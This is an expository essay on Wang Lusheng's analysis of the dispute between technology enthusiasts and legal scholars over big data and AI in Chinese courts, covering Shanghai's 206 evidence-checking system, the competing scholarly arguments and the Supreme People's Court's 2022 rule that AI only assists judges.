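# Wang Lusheng on the dispute between technology enthusiasts and legal scholars over big data and AI in Chinese courts

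## The article, its author and the court technology it addressed

Around 2018 Wang Lusheng (王禄生), a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, published an article in the journal 法学论坛 (*Legal Forum*) about a dispute over big data and AI in China's courts. Its title, 大数据与人工智能司法应用的话语冲突及其理论解读, translates roughly as "The discourse conflict over the judicial use of big data and artificial intelligence, and a theoretical reading of it". Technology enthusiasts, who could be of any profession, expected big data and AI to make courts faster, more consistent and fairer. Legal scholars doubted that software could do a judge's work, or that it should. Wang calls this clash a discourse conflict (话语冲突). A discourse is a group's shared way of talking about a subject, including whatever the group takes for granted.

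Chinese courts were adopting the technology while enthusiasts and legal scholars were still arguing over it. By 2018 they had put tens of millions of judgments on a public website, the Supreme People's Court had told courts across the country to automate more of their work, and police, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai were trying out software that checks the evidence in criminal cases. China has the death penalty, so an error in such a case can lead to a wrongful execution.

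Three terms recur in the debate. In official language, a smart court (智慧法院) is a court that has digitised its procedures and automated some of them. The term refers to a policy for all courts, not a separate class of court. Judicial big data is the large collection of judgments, case files and procedural records that engineers use to build court software. Judicial AI is software that assists with or performs tasks in deciding cases, such as checking evidence, finding similar cases and suggesting a sentence.

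### The smart court policy in 2018

The policy grew out of a more ordinary effort to computerise court work. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, begins with the Supreme People's Court's five-year plan for "informatisation", which covered 2013 to 2017. In November 2013 the Court also issued rules on publishing judgments online and an opinion on three public platforms, which covered the progress of cases, judgments and the enforcement of judgments. It revised the publication rules in August 2016 and added a platform for trial broadcasts the same year. Courts still keep some judgments offline, including those in cases involving state secrets, crimes by minors or divorce.

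The stated purpose of publication was openness, but it also produced data. Zuo and Wang (2020), in *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, trace judicial big data to these platforms and warn that the judgments site in particular causes problems for researchers who use it. (The second author is Wang Chanyuan of Sichuan University, who has no connection to Wang Lusheng.) One difficulty is that a judgment is the court's own finished account of a case, so software trained only on judgments learns from what judges chose to write down and misses much of what happened in the case. Case files contain more, and in July 2016 the Supreme People's Court told courts to create electronic files while a case was still in progress, which gave developers inside the system a richer source than the public had.

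The central document was the Supreme People's Court's Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction, issued on 12 April 2017. Such an "opinion" gives lower courts policy instructions and does not decide a case. The Court wanted all court business to run online, every stage of a case to be open as far as the law allows, and judges, parties and the public to have "intelligent" services. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, included smart courts in its national AI plan and listed collecting evidence, analysing cases and reading legal documents as uses for AI.

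What was all this for? Papagianneas measures the programme against four aims of the wider judicial reform.

The most obvious benefit of court technology is efficiency. Chinese scholars were writing about a "litigation explosion", and a court that automates filing, scheduling and drafting can handle more cases with the same staff.

The slogan for consistency is "same case, same judgment" (同案同判), meaning that similar cases should end in similar decisions. The tool for this is a search system that shows judges earlier cases. The Supreme People's Court had one on its legal information platform, Faxin, from 2016.

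The third aim combines transparency, which lets the public see what courts do, with supervision, which lets a judge's superiors monitor the judge's work. Earlier reforms had allowed the judges who heard a case to issue the judgment without a court leader's approval, and had made them answerable for their mistakes. Leaders who no longer approved judgments wanted another way to monitor judges, and a case-management system that logs each step provides one. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on judges' responsibility and the supervision of trials on the same day as the smart court opinion.

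Fairness, the last aim, is the hardest to define. Critics of automated justice in other countries usually argue that efficiency puts fairness at risk, while Chinese officials present smart courts as a way to increase it. Papagianneas identifies several meanings of the word. Some concern procedure (due process, accountability inside the court and visibility to people outside it). Others concern results, including convenience for users, social stability and the legitimacy of the system. A tool could easily serve one of these and harm another. Software that hurries a case to settlement, for example, may be convenient and good for stability but give a party less opportunity to be heard.

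The Supreme People's Court had no instrument devoted to AI until December 2022, when it issued an opinion on regulating and strengthening the technology's use in courts. Enthusiasts and scholars in 2018 were therefore arguing before the Court had set the limits. Zuo Weimin (左卫民), in *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), judged that China gave legal AI more weight than many countries did in official policy and academic research, but had weak results in actual court work. The United States had some local successes with much less government backing. Zuo attributed China's weak results to poor preparation, differences in research method, a shortage of adequate legal data and the limits of the technology itself. Legal AI has changed a great deal since, but if his assessment was right for its time, many of the claims on both sides in 2018 were forecasts about tools that hardly worked yet.

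### What the "206" system did

The best-known exception, or at least the most ambitious attempt at one, was Shanghai's 206 System, whose full name is the Shanghai intelligent assistance system for handling criminal cases. The number stands for 6 February 2017, the day the Communist Party's central commission for political and legal affairs told the Shanghai High People's Court to build it. The AI company iFlytek was the main technical partner.

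The system was a response to wrongful convictions. In a Chinese criminal case, the police assemble a written file, prosecutors bring the charge based on it, and judges rely heavily on it at trial. A defect in the police file can therefore remain uncorrected through to the verdict, especially when the three institutions disagree about how much evidence is enough. The builders of 206 wanted all three to use the same standard and to catch defects early.

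In the first step, which involved no AI, practitioners listed the evidence a file should contain for each crime and the form each piece should take. For a killing, such a list would include the crime scene record, the autopsy report, the identification of the weapon and the interrogation records.

Officers then load the documents from a real case into the system. Text recognition makes scanned pages searchable, and the software picks out names, dates, places, signatures and seals.

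Next the software compares each document with the rule for its type. Chinese law requires at least two investigators at an interrogation, for example, so a record with only one name triggers a warning. The software also compares the documents with one another. If the suspect's statement mentions a kitchen knife but the list of seized objects has a folding knife, the software can mark the mismatch for someone to check.

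A person responds to the warning by supplying the missing item, correcting the record or explaining the discrepancy. The file then goes to the prosecutors and the court, who work on the same platform. The system can also show judges similar cases and a reference range for the sentence.

Shuai Yinan (帅奕男), then a doctoral student at East China University of Political Science and Law, grouped 206 with similar tools in Chongqing's courts and described their method as guidance by checklist. According to Shuai, this saves staff time on each case and gives judges a more standardised path to a decision. Papagianneas divides the functions of 206 into assistance, management and oversight, although the system's name mentions only assistance. For example, a program that alerts an officer to a missing signature can also report to the officer's superior how often signatures are missing.

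A clean result proves rather little about guilt. If the police coerce a confession, and two investigators and the suspect sign the record, the file will pass every formal check. If the police have also shaped the witness statements to fit the confession, comparing the documents will turn up nothing either. The system is good at catching carelessness but much weaker at detecting a file that somebody has deliberately made consistent.

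Pan Yonglu (潘庸鲁, 2018) was an official of the Shanghai High People's Court, which built 206. In *人工智能介入司法领域路径分析* ("An analysis of the paths by which AI enters the judicial field"), Pan argued that AI could not yet choose between pieces of evidence or judge how much each one proves, and that it should remain a tool in the judge's hands. The court's president, Cui (2017), had been far more optimistic the year before in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, describing a leap in Shanghai from big data and "Internet+" to "AI+". The two positions are compatible in principle, since the court also presented its system as an aid, but they differ widely in tone.

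### Wang Lusheng's work and public statements

Wang was familiar with this technology. In September 2019, when he was deputy dean of Southeast University's law school, the school held a symposium on big data and law with iFlytek, the company behind much of 206. Cheng (2019) covered it for the newspaper *China Daily* in *Legal profession should make better use of technology*. Most of the speakers Cheng quotes were promoting the technology. Zhou Youyong, a vice-president of the university, called new technology a critical way to make litigation easier, and an iFlytek executive promised further products for the legal system.

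Wang's remarks were narrower. He said that AI could not fully understand legal documents but was already good enough for some routine procedures. As an example, he cited his group's large database, in which several hundred judges had summarised the points in a trial where errors tend to occur. He said software could easily use it to recognise some systematic mistakes.

The design resembles the first step of 206, since people with experience write down what to look for and the machine then looks for it. It also has the same weakness, that a mistake none of the judges thought to list will probably go unnoticed. The example shows that by 2019 at the latest Wang was helping to build court tools as well as studying the arguments about them. A short newspaper quotation cannot show that he held exactly these views when he wrote the article a year or so earlier, but it does make him hard to place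 in either camp.

His other papers cover related subjects. One from 2018 discusses the technical obstacles to developing judicial big data and AI. Another, published in the journal 法商研究 in 2019, examines the risks of the two technologies and the ethical rules that should govern them. A third, from about 2020, starts from France's ban on judge analytics. A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict the judges' behavior, and it carries criminal penalties. Chinese courts publish judgments with the judges' names on them, and court managers have reason to want the kind of comparison that France outlawed.

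By November 2024 Wang was president of the Digital Law Research Society of the Jiangsu Law Society, the provincial body for scholars and practitioners in the field, and director of Southeast University's social sciences department. According to Southeast University's *The 2024 Annual Conference of the Digital Law Research Association of Jiangsu* (2025), the society's annual meeting that month drew 545 papers, and courts and prosecutors' offices from across the province presented systems they already used. A judge's assistant from the Jiangsu High People's Court spoke about remaining problems, including data sharing and information security. These are administrative concerns, largely separate from the question of whether courts should use such systems at all.

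At the same meeting the university released a legal language model, a program that generates answers to legal questions. Its Chinese name, Faheng, means roughly "law balance" and alludes to a line in the ancient *Book of Lord Shang* that compares law to a state's weights and measures. The developers trained it on judicial cases, legal texts and scholarship, used feedback from legal experts, and added a search function so that it could draw on retrieved material when it answers. They made the model available for download on open-source platforms. In March 2025 the law school's Digital Law team released Faheng-R1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. *Southeast University launches China's first deep reasoning legal AI model 'Faheng-R1'* (2025) describes its uses as legal consultation, drafting and case analysis, for lawyers, companies, researchers and the general public.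 Testing began with the law school's own staff and students. Faheng composes its own answers, whereas 206 checks a file against a list that people wrote in advance.

Wang seems to have been more a leader than a developer of Faheng. In July 2024 he led the Digital Law team's visit to Zhejiang University, where, as Southeast University (2024) reported, the visitors saw that university's own legal model and discussed how to develop such models. He led a similar trip to a research centre on intelligent justice in September, according to Southeast University's *Prof. Wang Lusheng and His Team From Digital Law Team* (2024). Southeast University's (2025) account of a staff seminar in March 2025 names Bi Sheng, a colleague who went on both visits, as Faheng's main developer.

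## What the enthusiasts and the legal scholars claimed

Cui, the court president in Shanghai, began the argument for judicial AI with legal formalism, the view that law is a closed and logically complete system of concepts that courts apply by syllogism. The legal rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the judgment follows. If a statute punishes anyone who steals more than a certain sum, and the defendant stole more than that sum, the court must convict. Cui wrote that, on this view, a machine that follows the logic of legal reasoning can reach a just result.

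If formalism is true, every case has one correct answer, which anyone starting from the same rule and facts will reach. When two judges decide matching cases differently, at least one has made a mistake, perhaps by missing a rule or letting a friendship influence the decision. Cui's promises address these causes. Judges have limited memories and spend hours looking up statutes and earlier cases, so software that searches for them saves time and makes a missed rule less likely. Judges also differ as individuals, so a common standard of reasoning and access to all similar cases should bring "same case, same judgment" closer. Finally, Cui argued that software can keep out some favouritism because it lacks the desires and attachments that judges have. Formalism alone does not support this last claim, because the people who choose the software's rules and data have their own interests.

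Cui only partly accepted the premise, treating formalism as only a "possible" basis for judicial AI and ultimately too mechanical. Critics of formalism had long compared the formalist judge to a vending machine. But Cui found legal realism, an American movement that stressed judges' experience and social interests over logic, too free. Cui settled on "open texture", an idea familiar from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which holds that a rule has clear cases and, at its edges, unclear ones. Software would pick out the easy questions and solve them by rule. For a hard question, it would draw a preliminary answer from the rules, both sides' statements and common sense, then check it against past cases.

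This theory is more sensible than formalism, but it supports the promises less well. When it is unclear how a rule applies, two competent judges can disagree without either being wrong, so pushing them towards the same answer needs a separate justification, such as equal treatment. The theory also requires someone to decide which questions are easy, and Cui left this to the software without explaining how it would be done.

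The 206 system's early results were limited. Pan reports that by 30 June 2017 it had taken in 60 cases and 19,316 pieces of evidence and had found 48 flaws. Cui's figures, which run to the end of October, are 65 cases, 20,192 pieces of evidence and the same 48 flaws. Either the system found no flaws in the material added over those four months, or nobody updated the count. Neither Pan nor Cui says how many of the flaws a careful clerk would have found without the system.

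The evidence on speed was better. Pan cites a sentencing system in Hainan that 307 judges in 25 courts had used by December 2017. It cut the time for standard sentencing cases by about half and the time for writing judgments by about 70 percent. These figures come from a newspaper report on a meeting where the provincial high court reviewed the system. The judges had produced only 1,423 sentencing tables with it, an average of fewer than five each, but large time savings on form-filling are still believable.

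### Sparse and poorly shared data

A syllogism requires facts, which court software takes from data. Cheng Fanqing (2018), in *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* ("Problems in building judicial AI in China, and responses to them"), argued that there was too little data. The police, prosecutors and courts each kept their own databases and restricted sharing for reasons of secrecy. Even within one institution, some staff could not see all its data. As a result, different institutions repeated investigations of the same case. The courts had also failed to draw on the legal databases that universities had been building since the 1980s.

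Cheng Fanqing also doubted the quality of the data. The rules for authenticating electronic evidence relied heavily on written records about the data, signed by investigators and witnesses. If the data were false to begin with, more signatures would not make them true, and the software could not detect that they were false.

In *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2021), Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes the harsher accusation that some legal data were fraudulent because officials wanted to look good in performance reviews. Ji published a Chinese article with the same title in early 2018, so the argument probably dates from the same year as Wang's.

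Cui could reply that the Shanghai repository for criminal cases held 16.95 million items by the end of June 2017. But about 16 million of these were judgments, which contain less detail than case files, and the library of cases held 9,012.

Cheng Fanqing gave the best reply to the objection, treating the shortage as an administrative problem that officials could fix. New rules would require the institutions to share data, and a body with authority over all of them, such as the Party's central political and legal commission, would set up a single database. Officials would sign each record electronically when they created it and keep copies in several places, so that later tampering could be detected. The shared platform under 206 was already a step in this direction.

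This seems to answer the complaint about quantity, but it does less about errors that run through all the data. In *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of artificial intelligence"), Ji (2019) points out that statistics drawn from many cases can correct one judge's deviation and still preserve one that the whole system shares. If courts had trusted confessions too readily for years, software trained on a larger database would repeat the same error.

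### Experience, discretion and a disputed intention

Pan's objection to giving AI more than an assisting role would apply even if the data were perfect. Pan held that a judge relies on experience that nobody can fully write down, has discretion that the law grants on purpose, and must hear the parties and witnesses in person.

Pan's example is contract fraud. To convict, a court must find that the defendant intended to keep the other party's money unlawfully. In a version of Pan's problem with an invented sum, a defendant signs a supply contract, takes an advance of one million yuan and delivers nothing. The defendant admits all of this but denies intending to keep the money and says that the business failed.

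A fixed checklist is useful for this file. It can require the contract, the papers for any collateral, the bank records and a signed record of the interrogation. If the police forgot the bank records, the software flags the omission before trial. It also shows a warning if the contract and the bank records give different dates for the payment.

Suppose the file is complete and all its documents agree. The bank records show that the defendant spent 600,000 yuan on raw materials, 300,000 on old debts and 100,000 on a car. In Pan's account, private spending and debt repayment suggest that the defendant intended to keep the money, since the victim is unlikely to get it back, while spending on production suggests the opposite. The defendant's finances at the time also matter. Someone might pay off an old supplier to settle up before disappearing, or to keep a workshop open long enough to fill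 the order, and the bank entry would be the same either way. A longer checklist could require evidence about the defendant's finances, but the court would still have to decide which explanation to believe.

Pan argues that the judge has to draw that inference after hearing the defendant questioned in court. Under Cui's theory this is a hard question, so the software would offer a preliminary answer and compare it with earlier cases, and the judge would then decide with better information. Both leave the decision to the judge, but they disagree about how much of the inference software could learn. Shanghai had not yet tested this on contract fraud, which was not among the seven crimes for which it had finished evidence standards by October 2017. Those seven did include fundraising fraud, which depends on the same kind of intention.

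The enthusiasts' strongest answer is that judges' experience shows in their decisions. If good judges infer intention in a regular way, a program that learns from enough of their decisions can find the pattern. Otherwise, their decisions are inconsistent, which is the problem the courts wanted to solve. Cui claimed that deep learning would give the 206 software the functions of logical thinking and of judgment from experience. That was a large claim for software that was mostly a checklist, but it is much easier to believe now because language models can set out both stories about the bank entry and argue for one of them. Pan's view that AI was too "linear" for such work applies to the tools of 2018.

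The other half of Pan's argument was that whoever decides a case must have heard it and must be answerable for the result. Chinese judges carry lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases, whereas even a better program could not be punished or shamed.

Giving evidence fixed weights is also dangerous. Cheng Fanqing compared it with the Carolina, a sixteenth-century German criminal code under which a confession was full proof and one witness counted as half. Modern courts largely gave up fixed weights because they could force judges to convict against their own assessment of the evidence. Chinese law already restricts that assessment more than many legal systems do, so software that only copied its rules of evidence could bring fixed weights back. Cheng Fanqing proposed a compulsory review in which a judicial officer would correct the software's assessment of the evidence and record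 the reasons, and developers would use the corrections to improve the program.

Pan's other main example concerns fairness. Zhao Chunhua ran a stall in Tianjin where people shot at balloons with air guns. Six of the guns were powerful enough to count as firearms, and the trial court sentenced Zhao to three and a half years in prison. Many people were baffled, since such stalls were common all over China. An appeal court changed the sentence. Pan argues that software would have given much the same sentence as the trial court, which had applied the text of the law correctly.

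An enthusiast could reply that the legal definition of a gun was at fault, and that changing it would help every stallholder. The appeal helped only one defendant, whose case had become famous. But legal definitions take time to change, and courts have to sentence defendants in the meantime.

### Legal argument as a formality

Ji worried more about the hearing than about the case file. Ji distinguished legal interpretation, which works out what a legal text requires, from legal argument, in which people make claims, give reasons and answer objections. Software suits interpretation far better than argument. In an argument, the parties can raise considerations that nobody had listed, and the outcome has authority partly because it survived their objections.

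Ji describes how automation could undermine this. The software fixes the issues in advance based on past cases, which narrows what the parties can usefully say. It then drafts a judgment. Officially the draft is only for reference, but a judge with too many cases and a legal deadline for each will sooner or later come to rely on it, and the hearing can then change very little. Ji calls AI and big data a potential "guillotine" for courtroom debate. Responsibility also becomes unclear, because the judge and the software company have in effect decided together and each can blame the other. The courts would have brought in the software to remove personal bias, but it would contain its makers' own choices, which nobody in the courtroom could examine.

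Courts in Shandong had already begun using software to calculate criminal sentences in 2006, starting in Zichuan District. The district court's president defended it by saying that judges in a rural, mountainous area often had poor professional training and abused their discretion. Ji thought the effort deserved credit and strongly supported software that only helped judges search and avoid omissions, but objected to making judges base their decisions on software. Ji argued that such programs can apply a rule once someone has chosen it, but cannot properly represent the higher-order rules that decide which of two valid norms should prevail.

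The Zichuan defence is a problem for the sceptics. Automation threatens something valuable when judges are careful and honest, but parties may not be getting a real argument even without automation if their judges are careless or corrupt.

Cheng Fanqing thought that rules could prevent the slide into dependence. In February 2017 China's health authorities had said that AI could assist with a diagnosis but a qualified doctor must make the final one, and courts could adopt the same principle. If the software went wrong, the judicial officer who used it would be liable first, unless the officer could promptly show that the developer or manufacturer had caused the error. This would make rubber-stamping riskier but would not give judges more time. By Pan's figures, criminal judges in lower courts on the coast were each finishing more than 200 cases a year, which leaves little more than one working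 day per case.

Ji offered a more ambitious reply, trying to work out how computers could handle argument itself. One proposal divides each step of a dispute into a claim, facts, grounds, proof and rebuttal, and includes a measure of the step's reliability. Another weights legal considerations, such as good faith or the protection of reliance, according to how they connect.

Ji illustrates the weighting with a network of six unnamed considerations, here called A to F. C is linked to A, B, D and E. D and E are linked to each other and to F. The simplest score for a consideration is its number of links. A second method, borrowed from sociology, replaces each consideration's score with the sum of the scores of those linked to it, and repeats this until the proportions between the scores stop changing. A link to a well-connected consideration therefore raises a score more.

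| Consideration | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After one round of adding neighbours' scores | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Settled proportions (highest = 1) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

C is the most important consideration by the first method but ties with D and E by the second, in which each further round multiplies every score by 1 + √3, or about 2.73. Ji's table gives C a final value of 0.89 and ranks it third, which appears to be a calculation error. The error is harmless in a journal, but in court software it would rank one legal consideration below two others, and the parties would probably never find out. The method also assumes that a well-connected consideration deserves more weight, which a lawyer might well dispute in a particular case. Ji did insist that legal experts supervise such systems.

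### Lawyers on both sides

Wang's own description of the two camps is available only second-hand. In *法治话语体系构建中的法律方法研究*, a review of Chinese work on legal method from 2018, Sun Guangning and Lü Yuzan (2020) report that he wanted to combine "technical knowledge" with "professional knowledge" and to limit technical power's intrusion on professional power. They also use the phrase "one practice, two sets of discourse", but do not attribute it to him.

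If "the professionals" means the lawyers, their views in these texts ranged from enthusiasm to caution. Cui, the clearest enthusiast here, was a chief justice. Pan, who worked for the same court while holding a postdoctoral post at a university of political science and law, urged limits. But Pan claimed to be optimistic about AI in the courts, and cited Cui for the view that it could not replace judges. Pan also mentions serving judges who feared that the technology would add to their work, blur their responsibility or eventually replace them. Among the professors, Ma Changshan (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The reshaping effect of judicial AI and its limits"), welcomed judicial AI as a way to make justice more visible, but doubted that it could deliver substantive justice in hard cases.

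Cui, Pan and Ji have different kinds of case in mind. Cui's trial figures come from routine checks on paperwork. Pan writes about a disputed intention and a sentence that offended common sense, and Ji about a contested hearing. Someone could accept Cui's claims for routine checks and Pan's for disputed cases without contradiction.

Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor and colleague of Wang's at Southeast University, fits least neatly into the division between technology enthusiasts and legal scholars. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in AI legal studies"), Liu accused legal scholars themselves of thinking irrationally about AI. Some had treated theft from cash machines as an AI problem, although China had had cash machines since 1987. Others were designing punishments for robots. Liu called the prevailing attitude "AI optimism plus legal instrumentalism". Legal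 instrumentalism is the view that law and courts are tools for ends set outside them, such as effective government.

Liu was dismissive of court software, arguing that replacing a clerk's typing with speech recognition was no more profound a change than replacing handwriting with typing. Liu also argued that scholars had rushed to discuss how to use judicial AI before asking why courts should use it, and that its developers could hide their own prejudices or a company's interests in the code. Liu cites Wang's article as observing that discussion of judicial big data and AI had remained general rather than addressing specific fields.

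Liu's article is a polemic, and much of it attacks proposals for robot personhood and machine copyright, which have little to do with how courts work. It is good evidence that some law professors were enthusiastic about AI, but weaker evidence that many of them wanted it in the courtroom. The critics were also part of the official research effort. Liu and Ji both acknowledge state funding from major projects with the same title, on big data and the modernisation of the trial system.

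## Wang's explanation of the conflict and the responses to it

Sun and Lü report that Wang's remedy for the dispute was to combine technical with professional knowledge and to restrain technical power. This suggests that Wang traced the dispute to what each side knows. The works that cite the article contain this outline but little of Wang's reasoning.

Some of that reasoning probably resembles what Wang wrote in 2019 about the risks of judicial AI. According to *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice* (Papagianneas, 2021), Wang argued there that automation changes how courts produce knowledge, and that technical knowledge starts to matter more than legal knowledge. Judges who are good with the software may become better at deciding cases, however much law they know, and may gain more authority than their colleagues.

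Suppose two judges on a panel disagree about a sentence for theft. One has searched the database, narrowed the results to 40 cases and found a typical sentence of ten months. The other thinks the defendant's circumstances justify six months, but cannot tell whether the 40 cases are comparable or why the software returned them. The second judge may well be the better lawyer, but now has to argue against the ten-month figure.

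If the 2018 article reasons in the same way, the two discourses come from two kinds of expertise. Engineers see inconsistent sentencing as a lack of information that more data can fix, while lawyers see some of it as the result of judgment, which they are trained to exercise. Each view also makes the skills of the people who hold it more important, so the two sides would be arguing partly about who gets to decide.

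The two parts of the remedy may conflict. Training judges in data analysis combines the two kinds of knowledge, but it also gives the best-trained judges the advantage that Wang warned about. Limiting technical power would also require another measure, such as a rule allowing any judge to disregard the software without explaining why.

In 2019, Wang accepted that the technology could make procedure more standard and basic work faster. But he objected that people would start to treat judicial reform as a technical problem and look for a new program when the courts needed institutional change.

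Other scholars have borrowed from the 2018 article more than they have argued with it. Liu borrowed its remark that discussion was too general, and Sun and Lü borrowed its remedy. Zuo, who was also writing about discourse, thanked Wang for comments on a draft and cited two of his other works, but not this article. The printed references of Papagianneas's review also omit it, but it could still be among the 55 articles that Papagianneas collected, since the review does not cite all of them and the full list is in an online appendix. The reference list of Papagianneas's later thesis confirms that the "Wang (2019)" cited repeatedly in the review is Wang Lusheng.

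### How sceptical were the legal scholars?

Papagianneas found that Chinese law journals around 2018 were mostly favourable to smart courts. If the conflict was between technicians and lawyers, those journals should have been full of objections.

For the review, Papagianneas searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, in November 2019, keeping to leading journals and dropping articles that had no citations or fewer than six pages. That left 55 articles by 64 authors, of whom 80 percent were at universities, 17 percent at courts or other judicial bodies, and the rest at Communist Party schools. Most of the 64 specialised in criminal law or procedure. Of the articles, 85 percent came out in 2018 or 2019, the same period as Wang's.

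The authors' support for the technology varied with the aim they were discussing. Almost all of them agreed that it made courts more efficient, but they were more divided about consistency. Wu Xiyu and Qian Dajun both expected software to constrain judges. Wu wanted more consistency and thought courts should achieve it by restricting judges' discretion, mainly through automation. Qian thought that such restrictions would hamper the courts in interpreting the law and turn them into one more enforcement agency.

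Many authors expected transparency to increase trust in the courts by letting people follow every step of a case. Others objected that even the developers of a learning program may not know how it reaches its results. Li Ao and Wang Ya worried that private companies would determine outcomes through code they owned. Liu Yanhong had ridiculed much of the AI research in law, but in another article from 2019 called transparency the best guarantee of fair procedure, while warning courts against pursuing uniform decisions for their own sake.

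Papagianneas attributes the favourable tone to an instrumentalist view of law, which Liu had also complained about. Chinese courts are one governing institution among many, and their political tasks include carrying out central policy and keeping society stable. Instrumentalists value procedure when it helps to produce the right outcome. They therefore tend to regard a faster court as a better one, and may see the loss of judges' discretion as a purpose of the reform. Pan wrote in 2017 that "judicial efficiency is judicial justice in a sense", but argued a year later that AI should only assist judges.

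The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Papagianneas relies partly on what the authors left out, such as the possibility that faster trials will be less fair. But they may have had other reasons for omitting it. The policy was new, and only six of the articles included a case study, a survey or visits to courts, so most authors had little evidence of harm to discuss. Papagianneas also gives no count of favourable and critical articles, so "generally positive" is one careful reader's judgment. Papagianneas describes academic journals as one of the few places in China where open debate is possible, which makes fear of criticising the government a less obvious explanation.

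In the 2024 thesis, Papagianneas adds that books by He Xin and Ethan Michelson on Chinese divorce cases link pressure for efficiency to gender discrimination, and that the scholars in the review had not discussed this. That is a little unfair to them, since both books appeared after the articles in the review.

Others had the same impression of the legal profession. In *人工智能时代被告人质证权实现中的隐忧及其消解* ("Threats to the defendant's right to challenge evidence in the age of AI, and how to remove them"), Li Siyuan (2022) wrote that legal academia had, at least on the surface, greeted AI with great optimism and enthusiasm. Li did not share that enthusiasm, fearing that opaque algorithms would make it harder for defendants to contest the case against them. Li wanted defendants to be able to challenge data as well as ordinary evidence.

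Some legal scholars were therefore sceptical, and many were sceptical about consistency and fairness, but they did not speak for the profession. This is a problem for any account that divides the two camps by expertise. Papagianneas agrees with Wang that people who seem to be arguing about software often mean different things by words such as "fairness", but attributes the difference to what people think courts are for. That explanation fits Cui better, who was responsible for running a court system and welcomed tools that would help.

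The difficulty may weaken Wang's emphasis on power less than his emphasis on knowledge. Qian was one of the few authors in the review to point out that smart courts let court leaders supervise judges more closely. This would shift power from front-line judges to court leaders, although both groups are lawyers.

### Enthusiastic talk and weak results

Zuo counted publications to show how quickly discussion of legal AI was growing. A CNKI search for "law" and "artificial intelligence" found at most 10 to 15 publications a year before 2016, then 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017.

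But judges in one city told Zuo that the official system for finding similar cases returned poor matches. It covered only a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and was missing whole years. Many judges used commercial search tools online instead. In Jiangsu, whose "smart trial" system was one of the best-known in the country, some lower-court judges said they had never used it. Zuo does not say how many judges complained, so these reports are stronger evidence that the tools could fail badly than of how often they did.

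Zuo's comparison with the United States is less convincing. Some American states did use software to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend, but several of the other successes came from outside the courts. An algorithm that reproduced about 70 percent of the US Supreme Court's decisions over two centuries came from academic research. A program that reviewed confidentiality agreements with 95 percent accuracy, against 85 percent for 20 experienced lawyers, was a commercial product. Chinese courts look worse partly because Zuo compares them with universities and companies.

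Zuo attributed the enthusiasm to national attitudes. Western governments were cautious because people feared AI and cared about their rights, whereas many Chinese people saw AI as a useful tool and their government saw a chance to overtake the West. Zuo thought the results were weak because AI specialists preferred jobs at internet and finance companies, few law professors knew any statistics, and the published judgments left out the judges' discussions and internal reports on cases. Zuo also cited Wang's account of the technical problems, which described how developers still had to build maps of legal concepts largely by hand.

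Zuo's remedy resembles the first half of Wang's. Zuo wanted law schools to change their "genes" by hiring statisticians and computer scientists and teaching courses on legal data and AI. The second half, protecting professional power, has little place in Zuo's account, because judges who never use the software have not lost any power to it. If Zuo was right about the courts, the loss of power Wang warned about had mostly not happened yet.

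Zuo also counted academic research as part of the enthusiasm, as Papagianneas later did. If they are right, the main gap was between nearly everyone who wrote about legal AI and the judges who were supposed to use it, and both of Wang's discourses would be on the writers' side.

### Functionalism and normativism

A third explanation places the division within legal thought. Lei Lei (2026), in *数字司法的方法论立场* ("The methodological standpoint of digital justice"), contrasts two views of judging. Functionalists treat it as part of governing society, see law as a tool, and assess courts by results. Normativists treat it as the application of law, hold that courts must decide according to law, and start from people's rights.

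If a court used software to clear 1,000 debt claims in a month instead of a year, a functionalist would have good reason to be pleased, especially if the creditors got their money and nobody protested. A normativist would first want to know whether each debtor had a chance to raise a defence and received a decision with legal reasons.

Lei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, finds this tension at three levels. The first is knowledge, where calculating from data competes with giving reasons. The second is the old conflict between efficiency and fairness. The third is political, since technology can strengthen the courts but can also distort power within them. Lei thinks real courts are too complex for either view alone, and proposes using normativism as the foundation and functionalism as the tool.

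Lei's account has much in common with Wang's. Calculation and reason-giving are close to Wang's technical and professional knowledge, and both Lei and Wang would admit the technology on the lawyers' terms. Lei's functionalism also includes the instrumentalism that Papagianneas describes. The advantage of Lei's account is that it can explain the dispute even when no engineers are involved, since two law professors with the same training can disagree about judicial AI because one is a functionalist and the other a normativist.

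Wang's explanation does not fit every argument. Pan used the case of the Tianjin air-gun stall to object to automation, and that objection was an argument from results. A normativist could reply that being faithful to a law includes respecting its purpose, but the two views are harder to distinguish once judges may consult purposes.

An article in Xihua University's journal, *结构功能主义视角下人工智能司法的张力与进路调适* ("Tensions in AI justice from a structural-functionalist perspective"), is closer to Wang on power. Structural functionalism is the sociological study of how the parts of a society keep the whole working, and it differs from Lei's functionalism. The article attributes the problems of judicial AI to three developments: digital power has become part of the structure of the courts, algorithms have taken over some of the work of legal rules, and the judge's position has weakened. If this is correct,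 teaching lawyers and engineers to understand each other would not be enough, because the courts would still depend on the companies that supply their systems.

### The official answer

The Supreme People's Court settled part of the dispute with its opinion of 8 December 2022. However advanced the technology becomes, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge. Courts may use its output only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. Users may decline to use the software or stop using it at any time.

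This is close to what Pan and Cheng Fanqing had wanted in 2018, and it partly meets Wang's aim of limiting technical power. The similarity does not show that any of them influenced the Court, because the idea that software should only assist was already common. Several authors in Papagianneas's review had used it to dismiss the fear of robot judges. Papagianneas replied that technology can reduce a judge's control over a case without replacing the judge, and this applies to the opinion as well. The overworked judge in Ji's account, who comes to rely on the software's draft, would still formally decide the case.

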